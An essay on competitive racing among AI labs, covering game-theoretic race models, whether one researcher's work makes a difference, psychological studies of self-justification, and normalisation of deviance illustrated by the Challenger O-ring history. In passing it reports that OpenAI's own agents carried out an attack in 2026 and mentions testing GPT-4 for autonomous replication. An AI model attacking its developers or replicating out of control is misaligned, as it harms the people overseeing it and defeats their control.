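Each company can believe that it is more careful than the others, though they cannot all be right. In a hypothetical race where the risk starts at 20%, three more companies join in turn. Each expects its arrival to add 2 percentage points to the risk and its care to subtract 3, so it thinks it is lowering the risk by a point. If all three are in fact just as risky as the companies already there, together they raise the risk to 26%.

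Elon Musk's reason for building AI did not depend on his being more careful than a rival. He had once called AI "far more dangerous than nukes", and he explained in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet until he realised "it's happening whether I do it or not". He preferred being a participant to being a spectator. Anyone can reason this way, and each person who does makes it a little more likely that AI will be built whether or not the next person takes part.

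*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens to safety when several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

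Armstrong and colleagues also give the teams a level of enmity, which is how much they mind losing. It runs from 0, where a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The three researchers then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

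If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the equilibrium level of safety is μ/(en), where μ is the maximum capability, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. When μ is larger than en, the teams choose complete safety. More rivals give a team less reason to worry about what its own AI would do, because cutting precautions always helps the team to win, but its own recklessness causes a disaster only if it does win, which happens one time in n.

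The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2, so that the widest possible gap in capability is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes things much worse here, and so does knowing how capable each team is. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay in front. At this level of enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 keeps a safety level of only 30%. Frontier labs release models and publish test results, so they probably resemble the bottom row more than the top one.

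Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. When enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

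All the teams in this model have the same preferences, and competition alone determines how careful they are. This suggests that a company may not stay as careful in the race as it was when it joined. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, so the model favours joining an existing project over founding a rival one. But the model is very simple. The first team takes everything, and governments do nothing. It also leaves out the process Amodei relies on, in which others learn from a careful competitor.

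The economist Li Gan has built a more detailed, quantitative model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). Each lab bears only part of the risk its speed creates but keeps the whole benefit of arriving early, including better odds of a large commercial prize. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Gan sets up the model so that extra labs add no risk if everyone keeps to the same speed, so the whole increase comes from each lab racing harder.

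The third lab therefore adds 22 points of risk. On the simple formula, a newcomer with a one-in-three chance of leading could not make up for that even if its own AI were perfectly safe, because a third of 53 is about 18. The comparison is rough, since Gan counts risk from every lab, not just the leader. Gan also took the 75% from a forecasters' scenario and fitted the model to it. The result shows that d could be very large, but it does not measure d.

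### Have careful companies slowed the race?

OpenAI is the clearest case of worried people speeding up AI development. Sam Altman wrote shortly before co-founding it that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Seven years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Hinton told Lazarus that once Microsoft had the technology, Google had to release its own systems: "There was no choice." Hinton worked at Google, so he had some reason to say the company was forced to act. But he also saw it speed up from the inside, and he describes exactly the effect that d stands for.

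Amodei has conceded that a leading company speeds up the field, and Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too. Mowshowitz considers even the "top" in Anthropic's "race to the top" woefully inadequate. He also notes that Amodei, in his essay, admits a company can still push others to improve without being the leader, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could have had some of that influence while speeding up the field less.

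Anthropic has done much to make slowing down respectable. In June 2026 it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By the end of July, OpenAI's Sam Altman was also talking about the "need" to slow down, and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But OpenAI had disclosed an attack by its own agents days before, and Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", so the attack may have influenced people more than Anthropic's example did.

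So far the industry has mostly adopted more checking. In September six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model, labs respond to better safety research by racing faster, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain.

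Laboratory evidence suggests that both caution and recklessness can spread between rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a racing game in pairs. In each round they chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but made a costly setback more likely. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often they chose the unsafe option, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that it would. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had chosen it, and when they had fallen behind.

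These last findings came from an exploratory analysis, and a setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. If the findings carry over to AI companies, a careful company can encourage others to be careful as long as it keeps up, but it may be tempted to cut corners once it falls behind.

Nobody knows whether Anthropic's influence has outweighed its contribution to the race, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the company. The evidence that new companies speed up their rivals is somewhat more direct than the evidence that careful ones slow them down. Until 2026, hardly anyone at a leading lab was asking for a slowdown.

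### Would a pause by one company only change who leads?

An existing company faces a slightly different choice from a new one. Stopping would not undo whatever acceleration it caused by joining, and the company may now have a much better chance of leading than it had at the start. Someone could therefore think both that Anthropic should never have been founded and that it should not close now.

Anthropic argues that it would achieve little by stopping alone. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes the company as saying that a meaningful slowdown would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". According to Fudan University's summary of Anthropic's report, a company that stopped while others continued would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims.

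*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds 6–12 months. The leading company would probably fall behind an American rival if it stopped for half a year, and Chinese developers might take the lead if every American company stopped for a year.

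Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. The term fits Gan's model, where a lab would gain by speeding up again after everyone had agreed to slow down. It less obviously fits people who think they may be about to kill everyone. If they would gladly stop once they knew that their rivals had stopped, they lack assurance, and inspectors who can verify compliance would do much to solve the problem.

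Gan's model also suggests that a lone pause can reduce risk as well as change who leads. When one of the three labs cuts its research almost to zero, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is a large reduction for one company to achieve, but only about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs, which would lower the risk to 6%. The rivals' reaction depends on how much the prize is worth to them, and in some versions of the model they respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

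This kind of model leaves out politics, which might matter more. A company that paused development and gave up billions in revenue would show governments and rival labs that it meant its warnings. But it could do this convincingly only once, and if it resumed a few months later having achieved little, people would take the next warning less seriously. During the pause, it might also lose the researchers and the access to policymakers that made people listen to it.

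Lifland and his colleagues want a bolder signal. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and convince China that the pause was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing to it. Amodei still rejects a pause. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz sharply criticised an earlier essay in which, he complained, Amodei rules out doing very much by "saying flat out that others will go ahead regardless". Chinese officials read such statements too, and they have no reason to hold back if America's leading developers say that nobody will.

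Companies have slowed down on their own, but only briefly. OpenAI paused training after the attack in July. In November Anthropic put off pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". The AI Futures Project estimates from its modelling that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If he is roughly right, the delay was too small to test whether a company can stop alone and survive.

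### One employee's choice

A researcher who turns down a job at a frontier lab has much less influence than a company that pauses. According to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger may think that OpenAI will probably destroy the world even if she leaves, that Google would do it if OpenAI shut down, and that she at least gets a very large salary if she stays.

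A researcher's effect on the lab is the difference between her and the next-best candidate. Suppose the lab has 1,000 equally productive researchers, and the person it would hire in her place is 10% less productive. By refusing the job, she reduces the lab's output by 0.01%, or about 53 minutes' worth of output a year.

The gap between a researcher and their likely replacement is wider where talent is scarce. If only a few dozen people in the world can do a job, the lab may leave it empty for months or hire someone much weaker. High pay suggests that someone is hard to replace, since no company would offer an engineer tens of millions of dollars if it thought the next applicant would do just as well. The highest-paid people therefore have the least plausible claim to be replaceable.

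AI may also be changing how easily AI companies can replace their staff. Axios reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code in June 2026. Claude may soon be the next-best candidate for routine programming, while the few people who decide what it works on may become harder to replace.

Some researchers say that quitting wouldn't slow AI's progress, and also that staying lets them make AI safer. Both can be true if skilled programmers are plentiful and careful ones are rare. But then the researcher has to do something her replacement wouldn't, such as report a failed safety test that he would have ignored. If her work is making training runs faster, worrying about the product doesn't make it safer.

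Philosophers have long distrusted the idea that one person's part in a harm is too small to matter. In a 1975 paper called *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Jonathan Glover imagines 100 villagers, each about to eat a lunch of 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover thought it absurd to excuse the bandits for this reason. Each has still taken 100 beans, and a harm too small to notice counts as a fraction of the harm it helps to make up.

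Derek Parfit gave a grimmer example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too slight to feel, but together they cause agony. Parfit also warned against ignoring tiny chances when very many people are at risk. If a year's delay would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average. The researcher's 53 minutes, or 0.01% of a year, would save 8,000, provided that the whole field lost the time and not only her lab. But if AI would prevent all of the world's 60 million deaths a year, the same 53 minutes would lead to 6,000 more deaths. The smallness of her part doesn't excuse her from asking whether the work does more good than harm.

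The argument that someone else would do the work anyway is harder to answer than the argument that one person's contribution is too small to matter. If one of Glover's bandits stays at home and another man takes his place, the villagers lose the same number of beans. Parfit's response was that people should also ask what they do together. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman made a difference, yet between them they murdered him. On this view, an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Others, like Bernard Williams's chemist, would refuse for reasons unrelated to outcomes. The chemist is offered a job in weapons research that a keener man would otherwise take.

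Parfit held responsible the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. His response therefore would not apply if a lab could replace all of its researchers as easily as it can replace one, because they could not prevent anything by leaving together. That seems unlikely at a frontier lab, which can fill one vacancy in a few weeks but could hardly fill several hundred. The 1,386 people who have now signed *Pacing the Frontier* work at several such labs, and many of them would be very hard to replace all at once. They used the statement to ask the American government to help pace the field, but did not say that they would stop work without that help.

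## How do people come to feel justified in work that worries them?

A researcher can take comfort from the replaceability argument whether or not it is true in her case. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people come to accept comforting arguments. Some of their most famous results have held up poorly, and most of their evidence comes from students, so it can only suggest what may be happening inside frontier labs.

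### Cognitive dissonance

Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance* holds that people feel uncomfortable when they act against their beliefs and may relieve the discomfort by changing those beliefs. In the classic test, reported in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959), Festinger and Carlsmith gave 71 male students an hour of deliberately boring work. The students spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and taking them off again, then half an hour giving 48 pegs a quarter turn, over and over.

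The experimenter then told some of the students that his usual assistant was away, and offered to hire them to tell the next participant, a young woman who was secretly working for him, that the tasks were fun. He paid them either $1 or $20 (more than $200 in today's money). A control group told no lies. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group each student was in asked him to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5.

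| Group | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Told no lie | −0.45 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 |
| Lied for $1 | +1.35 |

Students paid $20 to lie had an obvious reason to do it, but those paid $1 had hardly any. Festinger and Carlsmith concluded that the $1 group made themselves more comfortable by deciding that the peg-turning task was quite interesting. In the researchers' account, the strength of dissonance depends on the fraction D/(D + C), where D is everything that clashes with what a person has done and C is everything that fits with it. The larger payment increased C, which weakened the dissonance.

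At a frontier lab, a salary of a million dollars also increases C, so the theory implies that a highly paid researcher should feel less need to believe that her work is good than a colleague who took a pay cut to join. It also implies that people who join out of idealism are more likely to deceive themselves than people who join for the money. But the salary has this effect only if the researcher can admit to herself that she is there for the money, and many people would rather not.

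Each group in the experiment had only 20 students. Festinger and Carlsmith had dropped 11 others from the analysis, all from the two paid groups. Three of the 11 had refused the job and two had told the woman the truth. People who refuse to lie are probably also the least likely to talk themselves into believing the lie, so excluding them could exaggerate the effect.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran a far larger test in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, with 4,898 people across 39 labs in 19 countries. They repeated a related experiment from 1983, which had only ten students in each group. In most of the labs, students had up to five minutes to write arguments for raising their own university's tuition fees, and they believed a committee would read what they wrote. Some were told they were free to refuse, while others were just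 told to write the arguments. A third group wrote about different topics instead.

The students then rated their support for the policy from 1 to 9. The average was 2.60 for those who had agreed freely, 2.66 for those who had followed an instruction and 2.14 for the control group. Writing the essay made students slightly more favourable, but free choice made no difference. This is a serious problem for the usual version of the theory, in which someone who follows instructions has an excuse and so less need to change her mind. The students who could refuse did feel much freer, so the experimenters had succeeded in giving them a sense of choice.

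The essay writers also felt more conflicted than the control group. But among those who had freely agreed to write, the students who felt worst about the essay tended to support the policy least, which is hard to explain if discomfort drove the change. A defender of the theory could reply that the students who supported the policy more felt better because they had already changed their minds. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out the simpler explanation that people who spend five minutes inventing arguments for something find some of them persuasive.

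The replication did not include the experiment with the pegs, so the $1 result still stands, though it rests on 60 students. The replication does not support the argument that lab researchers must be under strong pressure to believe in their work because they could resign at any time. Self-persuasion seems more relevant, because lab staff repeatedly explain their work to recruits, journalists and worried relatives. The measured effect was small, about half a point, and students remained firmly against higher fees. Repeating the same justification for five years may change attitudes more than doing so for five minutes, but nobody has measured this.

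### Motivated reasoning

*Motivated reasoning* means weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people can't simply believe whatever suits them. They try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. But their search for evidence is biased. Someone who hopes to do well at university may remember more of her successes than her failures, without noticing that her failures could support the opposite case.

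People can most easily believe what they want when the evidence is thin. An engineer will find it hard to persuade herself that her model passed a test it failed, but much easier to persuade herself that her lab is more careful than its rivals or hardly speeds up the AI race, because nobody knows how to measure these things. Unfortunately, the case for joining a careful lab depends on claims like these.

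Sceptics in the 1970s pointed out that a student who expects to do well may just have a good record. To show that the motive matters, an experimenter has to assign motives at random. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues did this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Autor explains their design to MIT students in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Pairs of people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a car driver. Each person wrote down what a neutral party would consider a fair settlement and guessed what the judge had awarded, earning a small bonus if the guess was close. The pair then had half an hour to settle, and both lost money for every five minutes they took.

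Everyone read the same testimony, but some people learned which side they were on before reading it and others only afterwards. Those who knew beforehand read it as a plaintiff or a defendant, and 28% of their pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same lawsuit again and compared the two sides' guesses of the judge's award. In the control group, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 higher than defendants, on average. The actual award was $30,560. They also describe an older experiment on fair pay, in which one person had earned $25 for seven hours' work. People thought $35.24 was fair for ten hours' work if they had done it themselves, but $30.29 if somebody else had.

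*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes an experiment in which students played a prosecutor or a defence lawyer and could earn €100 by predicting the court's ruling accurately. The money did not reduce their bias towards their own side, which suggests that they believed what they said. In Stark and Milyavsky's own study of 468 law students, the bias was stronger in people who disliked ambiguity. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that negotiators judged fairness more selfishly when they had more background material about the dispute, and the literature on AI risk offers an enormous amount of background material. Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to help either. Babcock and colleagues found that people who had heard about it expected it in their opponents but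 thought themselves immune.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. People who knew their side in advance again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. One of the statistical analyses favoured no effect, though Hippel and Hoeppner still counted the replication as a success. Even so, these experiments are better evidence about self-justification than most, because the participants did not choose their side.

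In their 1995 experiment, Babcock and her colleagues expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased opinion they had already formed. Many alignment researchers studied the dangers of AI before they had an employer in the field, but could only judge how careful their lab was after joining it. If the order matters for them as it did in the experiment, their estimates of the danger should be fairly free of this bias, and their opinions of their own lab much less so.

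### Bandura's eight forms of moral disengagement

Albert Bandura thought that people who do harm usually keep their moral standards but find ways to avoid applying them. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), he described eight ways of doing so. Most have some parallel in AI work, though a few parallels are weak.

*Moral justification* means presenting harmful conduct as serving a worthy purpose. Amodei's hopes of curing disease and defending democracies fit this pattern. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes the origins of the AI companies in similar terms. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders shared that ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. The result was four companies, each of whose founders could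 see their own project as a moral duty.

*Euphemistic labelling* hides harm behind mild or technical words, as Carol Cohn described among nuclear strategists. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI discussed whether the model could "autonomously replicate and gather resources". It judged that GPT-4 probably could not yet do this, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks", and released the model. This is bland language for a machine spreading out of control. But engineers write most technical reports in this style, and Sam Altman spoke bluntly in interviews, calling the worst case "lights out for all of us".

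*Advantageous comparison* makes an act look better by setting it beside something worse. Lab staff do this when they compare their employer with a more reckless rival. In 2023, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, compared the risk from AI with the many other threats to humanity. Häggström reports that Aaronson would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from continuing to develop AI, because AI might save humanity from those other threats.

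*Displacement of responsibility* means attributing one's actions to somebody else's orders or to circumstances. Nobody orders AI researchers to build superintelligence, so they tend to point to circumstances. "Technology happens because it is possible", Altman said in 2019, echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Musk similarly said that AI was "happening whether I do it or not". Interviews with AI engineers provide much better evidence for *diffusion of responsibility*, in which a group shares the work so widely that nobody feels answerable for the result.

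People can also *disregard or distort the consequences* of what they do. Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI's staff of something like this when he said they had not deeply internalised the stakes, but he was describing other people's minds. Hinton's claim that he sped up AI's arrival by only a week or two may also be an example, since it makes his contribution look very small.

Bandura's last two forms concern the victims. *Dehumanisation* means denying them human qualities or treating them as if they matter less. The closest parallel is the man who told Sun he worried that "the monkeys" might still be running the show. But there is no documented case of a lab researcher who fears a catastrophe and copes by thinking less of the people it would kill.

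*Attribution of blame* means holding victims responsible for their own suffering. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, the company's lawyers argued in court in November 2025 that his "misuse" of the product had caused or contributed to the harm. A legal defence shows little about how the engineers feel. No example of this form has been documented for the larger dangers, and it is hard to see how anyone could blame eight billion people for an AI system they had no part in building.

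Bandura's list is broad enough to fit almost any defence. A surgeon who says that an operation hurts but will save the patient's life is offering a moral justification, and a good one. An example from AI work therefore shows only that someone used a certain form of argument, not whether the argument was true or whether it eased anyone's conscience.

Some evidence suggests that these ways of thinking can affect behaviour. In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues let people set the strength of electric shocks that they believed another group would receive. Participants chose stronger shocks when their whole team shared responsibility for the level, and when they had heard the other group described as animals. This was a small laboratory study, but it varied the conditions and measured what people did.

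Bandura later studied staff at prisons in three southern American states with Michael Osofsky and Philip Zimbardo (*The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, 2005). Members of the execution teams justified the death penalty, denied personal responsibility and dehumanised the condemned more than other staff did. Staff who comforted prisoners and families did these things least, even less than guards who had no part in executions. By analogy, people who make AI models more powerful might feel a greater need to justify their work than people who try to make them safe. But Osofsky and his colleagues could not tell whether the work had changed the executioners or attracted people who already thought that way.

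### Spreading responsibility across teams

David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), a study of diffusion of responsibility among people who build AI. They asked about guidelines for responsible AI, which tell engineers to think about how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often felt that they lacked the power or knowledge to address such harm, or that doing so was somebody else's job.

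Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts made by different people. Programmers consider a module well designed if others can use it without knowing how it works inside, and the person who made it doesn't have to know what they use it for. Nobody could build a large system if every programmer had to understand all of it, but programmers who work this way also learn to regard most of the system as not their concern.

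Suppose one engineer trains a model that recognises people in photographs, a second turns it into a product that any company can buy, and a third builds it into a drone. Each defends their own part, perhaps truthfully, but none of them has asked whether the drone should exist. The first says the harm depends on how people use the model, the second says she can't investigate all of her thousands of customers, and the third says he had no say in how the model works.

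Many of the engineers Widder and Nafus studied imagined a supply chain in which ethical questions belonged to the person before or after them. The researchers found that companies tended to leave these questions to people with low status, and that concern for customers and reputation affected which problems got attention. They recommend that engineers start from the relationships they have, such as with the people who supply their components or use their code, because guidelines that assume one person can oversee everything are impossible to follow.

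Their findings differ from Bandura's account in that an engineer in a modular project may have no guilt to get rid of. She learned early in her career that how a component is used is not part of her job, and the way the work is organised confirms this every day. A manager who wanted her to feel more responsible would have to change the job, because encouraging her to be more honest with herself would do little.

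The interviews covered AI work in general, and the harms at issue were mostly more ordinary than extinction. Frontier labs also differ from a long supply chain because one company handles most stages, from training a model to testing and selling it, and its leaders can see the whole process and stop it. But an engineer who speeds up training may assume that the safety team will catch any problem, while the safety team may only be able to advise. No published study seems to have asked the people at each stage of a frontier model's development who they think is responsible for its release. Such interviews would be fairly easy if a lab allowed them.

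### Why aren't the most senior people the least afraid?

According to Samuel Marks, senior staff fear the dangers of AI more than other staff do. If people coped with dangerous work by denying the danger, those most deeply involved should fear it least. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, all signed a public statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI, so Häggström considers it "untenable" to suggest that such leaders don't know about the risk.

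He offers four other explanations. The leaders may think somebody else would build the technology anyway, or that humanity needs their company to build it first. They may work in a macho culture that assumes "we can handle it", or they may be responding to commercial incentives. The belief that they can handle it requires them to think the danger is smaller than it looks, but under the other three explanations they can go on working while still thinking the risk is high.

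Festinger and Carlsmith's fraction, D/(D + C), shows why a researcher may feel justified in her work while still fearing it. D is the weight of her reasons against the work, and C is the weight of her reasons for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that D is 3 and C is 1, so her dissonance is 3/4. She could reduce it to 1/3 by persuading herself that the danger is slight, which would lower D to 0.5. She would get the same relief by keeping all of her fear and adding new reasons for the work until C reached 6.

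The most common answer in Sun's interviews is that a better world will follow the harms. This fits the second route, because it adds a benefit without reducing the harm. But it could be a sincere forecast that the researchers held long before they took their jobs.

Fear can even become one of the reasons for doing the work. A researcher might believe that her lab would run only half the risk that its rivals would. If she puts the rivals' risk at 10%, she will think her lab can lower it by 5 percentage points by taking the lead. If she later raises her estimate to 40%, the reduction becomes 20 points. The more frightened she gets, the more important her job seems. Lowering her estimate of the danger would weaken her justification, so there's no reason to expect her to do it.

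This makes dissonance theory compatible with what Marks described, but the theory is almost too flexible. If fear fell with seniority, its supporters would call it denial, and if fear rose, they could say that people had added justifications. The theory needs a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, and the bargaining experiments suggest one. Lab staff should be no calmer about AI than equally informed outsiders, but should think better of their own lab and worse of its rivals.

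Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is weak evidence against this prediction. Someone who needed to admire his employer to feel at peace probably wouldn't have volunteered that. He may still have other beliefs that make it easier to stay, such as that every other lab is worse, but his case shows that fear and loyalty don't always lead people to flatter their company.

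Selection could also produce the pattern without anybody changing their mind. Suppose a lab hires 100 people, half of whom are worried about AI. Over five years, 60% of the unworried leave for better-paid jobs elsewhere, but only 20% of the worried leave, because the rest think their work matters too much to quit. The lab keeps 40 worried people and 20 unworried ones, so two-thirds of its long-serving staff are worried, compared with half of its recruits. Selection can also work the other way, since some of the most frightened people resign, as Coxon did. Without figures on who leaves and why, we cannot tell which effect is larger.

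Selection could also explain the justifications. People who find the replaceability argument unconvincing mostly don't apply to frontier labs, and some of those who stop believing it leave. The labs could therefore employ hundreds of researchers who have a justification for being there, even if none of them had rationalised anything. Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment has a similar problem, because they dropped the students who refused to lie.

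### Why has nobody run the experiment?

There appears to be no published experiment on self-justification among frontier-lab staff. The most obvious obstacle is that experimenters can't randomly assign people to work at OpenAI, the way Babcock and her colleagues could assign participants to be plaintiffs. They would also need a company's permission to reach enough of its staff, and its lawyers would probably not want a record of how dangerous employees think the product is. Many lab researchers also know enough psychology to guess what an experiment is testing. Vaidis and colleagues had to exclude 411 people who had guessed, even though most of their participants were ordinary students.

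In other fields, psychologists have looked for alternatives to random assignment. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the 2024 replication, discusses studies of military conscription, where the state decides who serves, and of hazing in student fraternities. A lab could do something similar with hiring by surveying all of its applicants, then returning two years later to those who narrowly got a job and those who narrowly missed one. If the two groups still agreed about the danger of AI but now disagreed about how careful the lab was, the job would be the most likely cause.

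A simpler experiment would take an afternoon. The experimenters would show staff a plan for testing a dangerous model, tell a random half that it came from their own lab and the rest that it came from a competitor, and ask everyone how safe the plan was. If the effect were about as small as the one in the essay experiment, they would need around 230 people in each group for a good chance of detecting it. A large lab has enough staff for that. The experimenters would have to write the plan themselves, though, because staff would recognise a real one.

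## How does a practice once thought unacceptable become normal?

A group's standards can change even when none of its members changes their mind. Suppose a lab's safety team always spends 14 days testing a model before release. One release is urgent, so the team finishes in 10 days, and nothing goes wrong. The team then plans 10 days for the next model and finishes in 8. Everyone still believes in thorough testing, but they now consider 8 days thorough. Individual self-justification may contribute, but much of the change happens in schedules, forms and precedents.

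The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term *normalisation of deviance* for the process by which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard. She developed the idea by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

### The seals on the space shuttle

The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments. A main rubber O-ring and a backup, each about 0.28 inches thick, sealed every joint between them. Burning gas reached the rings, which neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

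| When | What engineers found | How NASA and Thiokol responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a pressure test, the joint opened slightly when it should have closed | Kept the basic design, later with larger rings and thicker shims |
| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas burned away 0.053 inches of a main ring | Went on flying and tested the putty that shielded the rings |
| February 1984 | Gas damaged main rings in two joints | Approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion" |
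| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, gas had passed a main ring and heated its backup | Called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | One main ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup lost 0.032 | Imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it before every flight |

In 1984 Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. The difference of 0.005 inches became a "safety margin", and engineers now had an acceptable level of damage for a part that was not supposed to be damaged at all.

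The damage in April 1985 was nearly twice the calculated maximum. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, explained that the calculation applied only to rings that had sealed, and that a weak leak test had missed a faulty one. NASA adopted a stronger test, in which technicians forced air into the joint at higher pressure, but the air also blew holes in the protective putty, which let gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints in two stages, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Mulloy and Thiokol's engineers knew about this side effect.

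*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes a five-step sequence that NASA repeated launch after launch. Engineers saw a sign of danger, officially recorded it, reviewed the evidence, and officially accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew. When it came back safely, the damage they had accepted became a precedent for the next review. Each departure from the original design looked small because they compared it with the previous departure, and hardly anyone compared it with the design itself.

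Safe flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the Challenger disaster without losing a crew. If each flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. Even at a 10% risk per flight, the chance would have been about 8%. The burn damage to the O-rings, which was getting worse, was better evidence of the risk.

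### The night before the launch

The forecast for Challenger's launch was much colder than for any earlier flight. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), but their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The shuttle took off at 36°F.

The engineers lacked the data to persuade NASA, but they had more than they used. Thiokol had tested how well a squeezed ring springs back to stay in contact with moving metal. At 100°F it kept contact throughout, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The Presidential Commission also lists the joint temperature for every flight. All four flights below 65°F had come back with damaged rings, compared with about half of the warmer ones, but nobody made that comparison on the night.

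Vaughan first expected to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules, but she changed her mind when she learned what NASA's terms meant. Members of the commission had been angry that Mulloy "waived" a launch constraint, because they thought this meant he had ignored a ban on flying. At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record of an exception that the review had justified. Engineers also wrote "acceptable risk" on the documents for every part of the shuttle, because everyone agreed that the vehicle could never be perfectly safe. Vaughan concluded that "conformity, not deviance" had caused the disaster.

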